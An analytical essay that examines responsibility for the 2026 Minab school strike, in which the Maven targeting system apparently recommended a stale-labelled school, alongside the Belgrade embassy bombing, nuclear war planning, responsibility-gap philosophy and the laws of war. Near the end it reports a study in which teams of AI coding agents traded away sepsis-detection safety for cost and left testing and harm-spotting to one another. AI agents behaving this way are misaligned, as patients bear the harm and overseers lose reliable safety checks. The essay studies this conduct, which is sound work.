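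Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Maven as a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. Maven combines satellite images, radar and human intelligence, and uses Claude to scan and summarise documents. Albergotti adds that the military's AI is mostly meant for unknown or moving targets. The school was not that kind of target, because it stood on a site that analysts had probably listed years earlier.

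Reports use the figure of 1,000 both for targets struck and for targets suggested by AI. General Caine used it for the targets US forces struck in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both statements may be true. But the Israeli military has said that Israel and the US spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, so a model is unlikely to have discovered most of the first day's targets. It may have selected and ranked sites that people already had on file.

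The New York Times seems to contradict The Decoder. Its March story, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), states that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Much of this conflict probably comes from the meaning of "create". In the American system, a target is a formal record with an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A model that picks out a building has suggested a target, but an officer still has to create the record. On that reading, both reports can be right, and the denial is little evidence of how much the model influenced what officers looked at.

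The accounts of the coordinates are harder to reconcile. The Washington Post reports that Maven issued coordinates during planning, while the New York Times reports that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, created the ones for the school. Those officers may have used Maven. Neither account links Claude, as distinct from Maven, to the school. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg he didn't know whether or how the company's software was involved.

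### How a school stayed on the target list

The building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. According to the Post's analysis of satellite images, a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The Times found a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls painted blue and pink.

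The American record of the site was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, and either it or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for updating the school's entry. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defense official says that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, with layers of oversight, but may not look at it again until someone considers a strike. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the Times that the data the agency passed to Central Command still coded the school as a military target. It is less clear what kind of target the military thought it was. One of the Post's sources said a factory, and another wondered whether officials had taken it for an arms depot.

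At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report that drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The tool had no link to MIDB, the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. A US official similarly told the news agency AP that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago and that target developers didn't know.

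In July three sources told CNN that senior officers had also received more general warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets. Commanders put the targets on the strike list anyway. A later CNN story by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes two of the sources as saying that commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

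The reports don't show that any alert named the school, and a general warning about old data is easier to ignore than one about a playground. Still, checking the sites might not have taken long. If re-checking one site takes two hours, 50 analysts working ten-hour days could re-check 1,000 sites in four days. According to the Times, the two agencies that help develop targets have dozens and even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. Each site could have taken much longer, and those analysts had other work, but parts of the operation had been in planning for years.

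The evidence for the next step, Maven's recommendation of the site, is thinner. It comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September that cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the investigation, which reported that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The investigation also reported that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut work on proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes.

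Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. According to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026), such teams help commanders confirm that targets are military sites, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by 90%. A former branch chief at one office told AP that the cuts also stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said that the list was already known to be out of date when he worked there. A specialist who only consulted the list might therefore have missed the school too, but one who searched the internet would probably have found it, since Reuters found a website with years of photographs of the pupils and an entry in a local business listing.

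The public doesn't know who approved the target. Staff usually nominate a target, legal advisers review it and a commander, normally a three-star officer, signs it off. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything seemed odd, common practice was to ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

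### The strike and the number of dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, a Saturday and a school day. Teachers in Minab began phoning parents to collect their children. At 10:15, according to AP, Iran's state media announced the closure of all schools. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but most survivors and parents place it between about 11:15 and 11:20, when many children were still waiting. Witnesses describe a second missile less than a minute after the first, and some accounts count three. Munitions experts identified the remains of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States, among the countries in the war, is known to have.

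The death toll is uncertain because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable. UN News (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported some of the higher early figures. Airwars (2026) spent months identifying victims by name.

| Source of the figure | When reported | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in the Washington Post | March | At least 175 |
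| Chair of the UN fact-finding mission, in UN News | March | More than 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, in Airwars | April | 156, including 120 students and a fetus |
| Bloomberg Government | May | About 180 |
| Iranian state media, in CNN | July | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |
| UN fact-finding mission, in EconoTimes | September | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars | October | 157 to 168, including 123 to 125 children |

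The lower figures are probably more accurate. The prosecutor lowered the earlier total of 168 after DNA tests, and an Iranian official would have had little reason to understate the toll. Airwars also found independent sources for nearly all the names on the prosecutor's list. The figure of 168 has persisted partly as a symbol, and Iran's footballers wore it on pins when they arrived at the World Cup.

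### What the investigations have found

By 11 March, a preliminary inquiry had found that the strike was an American targeting mistake, according to the New York Times. Cohen reports that the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, finished within a week, also pointed to the United States. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led from outside Central Command, was meant to replace this stage, but another source said the two could have run at the same time. Central Command also allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews had revealed, so commanders who were still ordering strikes may not have learned from the mistake.

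The outside investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April, and Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". The findings were still unpublished on 13 July, when lawmakers demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump has said both that he doesn't think the United States carried out the strike and that no report could be conclusive. In October Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth asking for a publication date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections (see also Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). The Pentagon had published nothing by 23 October, and no release seems to have followed in November. By contrast, AP notes,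 the department took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike on the school and another on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Accounts differ over which crime the mission found at the school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes a finding of "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The mission had written to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

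Anzalone also reports the mission's conclusion that the United States intentionally targeted the building, and did not hit it by accident while attacking the base next door. The American accounts largely agree on this point, though they all describe a mistake about what the building was. If the school was on the target list under a military label, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, even if the people who aimed them did not know it was a school.

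### Stale data or too much trust in Maven

On one reading, people and old data caused the strike, and AI had little to do with it. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a kind of human mistake common in war. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists. A former defense official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

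There is also a precedent from before such systems existed. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and gave the military false data about a building in Belgrade. Military planners assumed the agency had verified the data, and the resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy. The CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". Much the same explanation would fit the Minab strike.

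The other explanation, given by Bloomberg's sources, is that staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. These sources had taken part in the internal review, which gave them an advantage over the officials who spoke in March. But "some" personnel could mean a few people or hundreds, and the published summary doesn't say whether any of them were involved in targeting the school. Bloomberg also did not report that the software ordered the attack. The officials who blamed human error may have wanted to protect Maven, which the military was relying on every day, and the sources who blamed Maven may have wanted to protect their colleagues.

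The two readings can be combined into one account, in which a stale record went into Maven, Maven recommended the site, and officers took the recommendation as a reason for confidence. But the recommendation probably rested on the same old label, and if so, it gave them no new reason to think the building was military. An officer who saw the label in the database and the site on Maven's list might have wrongly counted them as two independent sources.

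If CNN and Bloomberg are both right, the staff also trusted software selectively, accepting a system's recommendations but bypassing automated alerts that the underlying data was old. That would be a clear case of automation bias if the same people saw both the recommendations and the alerts. If the alerts reached only senior commanders and not the officers using Maven, the problem was that nobody passed the warning on.

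Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. That is a fair argument for using AI to check targets, and some targeting experts want automated comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. But the AI that the military was using apparently had the site in its data and recommended it anyway. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Post that getting current and accurate data into the model had always been the biggest challenge. He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

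The two readings differ on whether the United States would have struck the school that morning without Maven. The first implies that it would have, because the label was enough. On the second, a slower staff with no ranked list might have chosen other targets for the first day, or spent long enough on this one to notice the playground. No published evidence shows which reading is correct.

### Whether it was a joint decision

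Of the six tests for a joint decision, public evidence is most complete on where the option came from. People labeled the building as military years before the war, and Maven reportedly included the site in its recommendations for the first day. However, one of the Post's sources said the building had been an approved target but didn't say when it was approved. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and it isn't clear whether the school was one of them. If commanders had already chosen it for the first day, Maven only repeated their choice.

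People apparently worked out the reasons only after the strike. One person familiar with the case told the Post that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list". But officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, according to a CNN source, who called it "obviously old info". So the explanation was available to anyone who looked. The early confusion suggests that at least some of those involved had not looked beforehand, but it doesn't show what the approving officer knew.

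The missiles hit the school within two hours of the first bombs, so commanders had almost certainly approved the strike before the war began. The relevant period is the weeks of preparation and the final day or two of review. The number of reviewers in that period and the number of targets they had to check are not public, so dividing the time by the number of targets doesn't help much here.

The other three tests can't be applied. The military has released no count of the Maven recommendations that officers rejected, and nobody has shown a comparable staff the same files without Maven's list. Comparing mistakes would require knowing how many other first-day targets had outdated labels, and how many of those Maven recommended. Cooper told Congress in May that he and his staff had spent a weekend looking into 39 incidents from a newspaper report and that only Minab matched an American strike.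 But the UN mission also attributes the strike on the sports facility to the United States. It isn't known whether Maven recommended that site.

These answers do not fully settle whether the three conditions for a joint decision were met. Even a recent photograph showed signs of a school, which is reasonable evidence that nobody effectively re-examined the recommendation. Someone may still have checked it and missed the error, since Albergotti points out that a reviewer with no older image for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the label. People and software plausibly responded to each other, because ranking targets by importance requires someone to say what is important, but no published account describes how this worked. Whether a different output from Maven would have saved the school depends on what was already on the list.

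Humans and AI may also have contributed differently to two parts of the decision. The outdated belief that the building was military came from people, and Maven seems to have passed it on unchanged. The choice to attack this site on the first day, out of the thousands on file, was more plausibly a joint decision. Maven's logs could show when the site first appeared on a recommended list, what priority it had, and whether anyone opened a current image before approving it. Investigators may already have those logs, but Congress was still asking for the findings in October.

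## Who is responsible when no single person has reviewed the whole decision

The public doesn't know who approved the school in Minab as a target, but a name would answer only part of the question of who is responsible. When record-keepers, a program and several reviewers have all contributed to a decision, it may be unfair to hold whoever signed it to account for all of it. Some people go further and conclude that nobody is fully responsible. Their argument has three steps:

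1. A person answers for a decision only if he or she could know and control what mattered in it.
2. In a joint human–AI decision, nobody could know and control everything that mattered.
3. So nobody fully answers for a joint decision.

Suppose the brigade crosses the river at a ford listed as passable in an AI summary, the riverbed gives way under the heavy vehicles, and eight soldiers drown. The engineers had reported that only light vehicles could cross there, but the summary left that out. The commander read only the summary, and the intelligence officer checked only the part about the enemy. The company that built the software knew nothing about the river. Each of them has an excuse that may be sincere.

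The commander didn't know about the engineers' warning, but could have learned of it with one call to them. If only actual knowledge counted, leaders could protect themselves from blame by knowing as little as possible.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for an outcome. Thompson rejected two common answers. One holds the person at the top responsible for everything, as when a minister resigns over a clerk's mistake. This gives the public someone to blame but reveals little about who did wrong. The other blames the organisation as a whole, which lets its members off too easily, even if an organisation can be an agent in its own right.

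Thompson instead holds individuals to account for what they contributed. Officials are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse officials who are to blame for it. Officials who could not have foreseen a particular error may still be at fault if they should have expected errors of that kind.

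On this view, a person can be responsible for part of the river crossing without knowing everything about it. The intelligence officer is responsible for passing on a summary after checking only half of it, and the commander for running a headquarters where that was normal. Responsibility is also not a fixed quantity, so having eight contributors does not reduce each one's responsibility to an eighth.

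But individual faults may be too small to account for the harm. Everyone may have done an adequate job, and the error may have come from how their work was combined. In later work, Thompson put more emphasis on the responsibility of the people who design and oversee an organisation, because they can often prevent such errors when nobody below them can.

### Machines that nobody can predict

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Manufacturers can normally answer for a machine because they know how it will behave. If the machine changes its behaviour by learning, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control that behaviour. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered blaming the programmer, the commander and the machine itself, and found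 each option unfair or senseless.

Matthias and Sparrow were both writing about machines that act on their own. Drinkall cites Matthias for the broader worry that when people and AI work together, agency can be divided between them in ways that make it unclear who is responsible. That worry is reasonable, but a joint decision, unlike the action of Sparrow's weapons, involves a person who could have refused.

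Unpredictability is also a weaker excuse when the error rate is known. Suppose tests show that the software is wrong about one ford in twenty. The commander can't tell which estimates are wrong but can decide whether that error rate is acceptable for a supply route or for an assault by the whole brigade. A commander who accepts the risk answers for that decision. Philosophers disagree about whether the commander is then also to blame for the eight deaths, or only for taking a risk that usually turns out well. A real gap in responsibility is most likely when careful testing gave no hint of the failure.

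### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish is more concerned that the wrong person will be blamed than that no one will be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that he or she had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on operators' mistakes, although the design of the instruments and automation had made those mistakes more likely.

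A staff officer who has two minutes to check an AI-written plan is in a similar position. The signature shows who approved the plan, but blaming the officer is fair only if he or she had the time, information and authority to do something else. If not, whoever set the two-minute limit bears more of the blame. The crumple zone therefore weakens the reply that a human always signs and so is always responsible. It does not support the conclusion that nobody is responsible, because someone put the officer in that position.

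### Tracking and tracing

Most definitions of meaningful human control focus on the person at the point of attack. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish policymakers, quotes the campaign group Article 36, which introduced the term in 2013. Article 36 asked for adequate information about the target, a positive action by a human to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

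In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The system can include people and procedures as well as software. The second, tracing, requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

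In the river example, tracking fails because the plan would have been the same without the engineers' warning, even though the warning bore directly on soldiers' lives, which the commander cares about. Pressing a button or signing an order does not change that. Tracing may succeed, because an officer who understood how the software summarised reports could have foreseen that it might omit a caveat.

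This account undermines the claim that a responsible person must have been able to know everything that mattered. It requires only that someone understand how the arrangement works and can fail, which is much less than a full review. That may be too little, because one engineer at the supplier might meet the tracing condition while nobody in the headquarters did, and the engineer has no say over whether the brigade crosses.

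Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished four gaps: in blame, in people's ability to explain their actions to one another, in officials' accountability to the public, and in people's sense of their duty to prevent harm. A joint decision can create one of these gaps without the others. For example, if the commander made an honest and reasonable mistake, nobody may deserve blame, but the army can still owe the soldiers' families an explanation.

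### Three reviewers who would all refuse

A review divided among several people can go wrong even when each of them is careful. Trabucco and Larsen describe the group that examines recommendations from Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings and other fixed targets. The group consists of a legal adviser, an intelligence officer, an operations officer, a munitions expert and, for air attacks, an air force engineer. Such a group will catch errors that one person would miss, but it can also approve a strike that every member would reject, depending on how it combines their views.

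Suppose three reviewers each judge three conditions for a strike, and each would approve it only if all three hold.

| Reviewer | Is it a military target? | Is the expected civilian harm acceptable? | Is the intelligence recent enough? | Should the strike go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Legal adviser | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Operations officer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
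| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the headquarters follows the majority view on each condition, it finds that all three hold and orders the strike, although nobody in the room supports it. Christian List and Philip Pettit call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma. When officers voted on the river crossing in the same way, at least one of them agreed with the result.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no voting rule can accept any consistent set of opinions from each reviewer, count all reviewers equally, treat all questions alike and always produce complete and consistent answers. A headquarters has to give up at least one of these properties, for example by letting the vote on the strike itself override the votes on the conditions.

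A longer checklist can make a strike more likely to go through despite every reviewer's doubts, even though the list looks more thorough. Suppose each of the three reviewers doubts exactly one condition, chosen at random, and an objection counts only if a majority shares it. With three conditions, the reviewers all doubt different ones in 6 of 27 cases, or 22%, and the strike goes through. With ten conditions, this happens in 720 of 1,000 cases, or 72%.

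Even without voting, a commander may overestimate how likely separate checks are to all be right. If three specialists each check a different condition, each approval has a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then all three are right only 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

All three reviewers in the table can truthfully say that they opposed the strike. They may still be at fault if they saw the result and kept quiet. Otherwise, responsibility lies mainly with whoever decided to count their opinions separately for each condition. If software collected the reviews and displayed "all conditions met", perhaps nobody made that decision deliberately, and the person who approved the software's use should have asked how it combined the reviews.

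### The American nuclear war plan

For most of the Cold War, presidents had sole authority over a nuclear war plan that hardly any civilian had examined in detail. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reports that military planners in Nebraska prepared it without proper civilian scrutiny. Presidents Carter and Reagan had asked for options that spared cities or limited an attack, but the planners worked without reference to this guidance. Pentagon civilians gained some control in the mid-1980s, and a thorough civilian review came only after the Cold War.

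Perkovich (2020) describes a recurring pattern in *The Bomb Still Ticks*, a review of a history by Fred Kaplan. A new president learns how much destruction the nuclear war plan would cause, orders changes and often believes they worked. The next president then finds that the plan still calls for more destruction than he can accept.

In the late 1980s two Pentagon officials, Franklin Miller and Gil Klinger, reviewed the targets in the US nuclear war plan. Klinger drew a circle with a fifty-mile radius around Moscow and counted 689 weapons aimed inside it. Kaplan says in NPR's *'The Bomb' Presents A 'Secret History' Of Nuclear War Planning In America* that the plan assigned 69 warheads to one missile-defence site and 17 to an Arctic bomber base usable only a few months a year. Miller's team cut the number of weapons the plan required from about 12,000 to 5,888 without questioning what kinds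 of target the United States should hit.

Probably nobody decided that the Moscow area needed 689 weapons. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb*, planners gave separate instructions for destroying a factory, the defence ministry and a railway yard in Moscow, although one weapon could have destroyed all three. A rule also required "high confidence" of destroying each target, so planners assigned several weapons to each. Every allocation followed the rules, and the excess was visible only to someone who looked at the allocations together.

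General Lee Butler, who took command of the nuclear bombers and missiles in 1991, recalls personally examining each of the plan's 12,500 targets in detail. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he says this took three years, or about eleven targets a day, and calls the plan "grotesque and irresponsible". Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the cuts. Kaplan emphasises Miller's role, whereas the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported in 1991 that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the latest review. The National Security Archive adds that secrecy hides whether Butler's reforms lasted.

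Butler's review suggests that someone could have learned what was in the plan despite its size. Earlier presidents could not have read it all themselves, but they could have ordered someone to do so, and the repeated failure of their reforms gave them good reason to. Their ignorance is therefore only a partial excuse, and a weaker one than that of a commander who has three days to cross a river.

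The case also shows why people might prefer not to examine the plan. According to Perkovich, Klinger joked to Miller that the two of them would stand trial at Nuremberg if they survived a nuclear war and the Russians won. Both men knew what was in the plan, although they had done more than almost anyone to reduce its excesses.

### The embassy in Belgrade

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows how an error can pass through several reviews. The CIA meant to propose the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency as a target. Tenet (1999), then the CIA's director, told Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* that an intelligence officer had the headquarters' street address but no coordinates. The officer estimated the position from three maps, none of which showed the agency's building, using a land-navigation method too imprecise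 for air strikes. The estimated position was that of the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

The CIA then reviewed the proposal at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The file contained no warning about the location, so military reviewers assumed it was accurate. They checked the building's coordinates against a database, but an analyst had entered the same information there, so the two were bound to agree. They also searched for protected sites nearby, using databases that still placed the embassy at its old address about four miles away. Some American officials knew the new address, but nobody consulted them.

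In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, testified that senior officers normally asked whether a target was legitimate and what else a strike might damage, but not whether the target's location was correct. Everyone involved examined a real question, but nobody checked how the address had been converted into coordinates.

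One officer came across the proposal by chance, remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block away, and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. That evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. He called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The officers in Naples thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters, and the strike went ahead, killing three people.

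Tenet told Congress that the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy was not the fault of just one organisation or individual, but he accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence agencies' part in it. At the same hearing, Hamre called the bombing the Defense Department's error and said that he and his colleagues were "absolutely responsible" for its systems and procedures. Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000) reports that, eleven months after the bombing, the CIA conceded that the blame covered people at all levels and fired one mid-level employee. It disciplined six others, including a senior official and four managers, with penalties from oral warnings to letters of reprimand. The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* reports that Tenet praised an official who had raised concerns early.

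People were held responsible for a decision that nobody had reviewed as a whole, though not equally. A mid-level employee received the heaviest penalty, as one would expect from Elish's account, while Tenet remained director until 2004. But managers also received penalties, and the testimony identified procedural failures that a search for one culprit would have missed.

### What the law requires commanders to know

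Nobody stood trial for the embassy bombing. A committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, recommended against an investigation. It said the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when another agency had supplied the false information. The committee relied mainly on public documents and did not speak to anyone who had directed the campaign. Its reasoning may have been sound in this case, but if courts applied it widely, leaders could avoid criminal liability by dividing up the work.

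International law has several other ways to assign responsibility, and they require different kinds of knowledge.

| Rule | Who answers | What a commander has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | A superior, for crimes by subordinates | That subordinates are committing or about to commit crimes, or enough that he or she should have known |
| Duty to take feasible precautions | Those who plan or decide on an attack | Whether the target is military, as far as practicable checks can show |
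| Reasonable commander standard | The commander whose judgement is in question | What a reasonably well-informed person would have concluded from the information available |
| State responsibility | The state | Usually nothing, unless the rule that the state broke depends on knowledge |

Command responsibility applies only when subordinates commit crimes. In the wording reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a legal information service, the superior must have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or punish those crimes. Software can't commit a crime, and if it recommends a clinic as a target and officers approve the strike by honest mistake, they may not have committed one either, so their superior may have no crime to answer for. The doctrine applies more readily if officers recklessly approve targets without checking them and their superior learns of this but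 does nothing.

The duty to take precautions fits joint decisions better because it covers planning as well as approval. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not joined that treaty, but lawyers generally regard the duty as binding on all states. The ICTY committee called the duty "high but not absolute". Commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means, but they needn't inspect every fact themselves.

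The committee added that a few failures don't prove the precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. That is sensible, but even a low error rate can mean a lot of harm in a large campaign. Hamre said the embassy was the only one of about 900 targets that staff had misidentified during target development. At that rate, 13,000 targets would include about 14 such errors.

In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the lawyer Natali Gbele argues that the duty to verify now extends to the AI itself. She writes that commanders do not meet this duty just by having a human present if opaque or poorly tested software has shaped what that human sees. This interpretation is not a settled rule, but it follows naturally from the older duty to assess the reliability of intelligence. A commander can ask how often a model is wrong and how old its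 data is without understanding its internal workings.

The ICTY committee held that the crime of unlawful attack requires intent or recklessness, so simple negligence is not enough. Failing to take precautions is therefore not automatically a war crime. Marta Bo accepts this in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She also thinks that failing to set up an AI platform to use recent data would itself breach the duty to take precautions. That would extend responsibility to people who configured the software months before anyone chose a target.

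The reasonable commander standard judges people by what they could reasonably have believed at the time. It dates to the Nuremberg trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because of the information he had. In the later case of Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the ICTY asked what civilian casualties a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

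Trabucco and Larsen say that commanders should learn how developers trained and tested a system, and what its risks are. They also say that commanders must stop relying on a system if its recommendations give reasonable grounds for doubt, even if their superiors have ordered its use. They argue that an Israeli commander could not escape culpability for civilian deaths by blaming Gospel, because people authorise the targets at several levels. That conclusion is a little quick, because authorisation at several levels shows that someone had a duty to check, but not who failed to do so or whether the failure was reckless.

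State responsibility avoids this difficulty because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and officials even if nobody can identify the individual at fault. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States apologised and agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. Likewise, if a ministry signs a treaty with a clause that conflicts with an earlier treaty, the state must answer for whichever obligation it breaks, even if an AI drafted the clause.

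However, the victims may have no court that can hear their claim. When an attack results from a mistake, a judge may also have to ask what precautions were feasible, so what individuals knew becomes relevant again. Compensation can repair some of the harm, but it gives little incentive to the officer who decides how long a review takes.

### What AI adds

These failures happened without AI, but AI can make it harder to find a person who made a particular judgement. In 1999, investigators could identify the officer who had got the building's location wrong and the method he had used. If a model had matched the address to the coordinates, they might have found only people who had bought, configured or trusted it. It is fair to hold those people responsible for errors that reasonable testing would have revealed, but less clearly fair for rare ones.

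Bo warns that software whose reasoning is hard to trace could seriously hamper investigations, though she notes that better logs would help. Logs might even improve on human memory. Tenet told Congress that people remembered the last call to Naples differently. A system could have recorded the exact words.

AI can also make a reasonable review procedure inadequate even if nobody changes it. By Trabucco and Larsen's figures, Gospel can produce 200 targets in ten days, compared with 200 days for a team of 25 to 30 analysts. If one group reviews them in ten-hour days, the time it has for each target falls from ten hours to thirty minutes. The reviewers may be as conscientious as before, so responsibility shifts towards whoever sped up target production without changing the review.

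Several AI agents may now divide the work before people see it, and they can neglect the whole much as people do. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared an agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

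The agents had to choose between the safety goal and the cost goal because they could not meet both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient across all 100.

Teams of agents tended to sacrifice more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An army therefore couldn't infer how a team of agents would behave from tests of a single agent, or from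 the same team's record on another task.

The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it. Across the models, the lone agent's safety score was 24 points higher than the team's, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. The link was weaker in the news task, and the adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

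Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder with the authority to change any part of the program. These results seem to add a practical problem to Thompson's objection to blaming everyone collectively, since giving every agent the same duty did little to make any of them act.

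The study covers only Anthropic's models, includes no military or diplomatic tasks, and uses another Anthropic model to judge the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. The researchers also treat the lone agent's choices as the standard, although a lone agent can be wrong too. The result is still relevant to a staff in which each section has its own agent, because an agent might notice the engineers' warning about the ford but leave it for another section to handle. Giving one agent the job of checking the whole plan could help, but if that agent missed the warning, the people who relied on it would have to answer for the crossing.

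## Rules and methods for overseeing joint decisions

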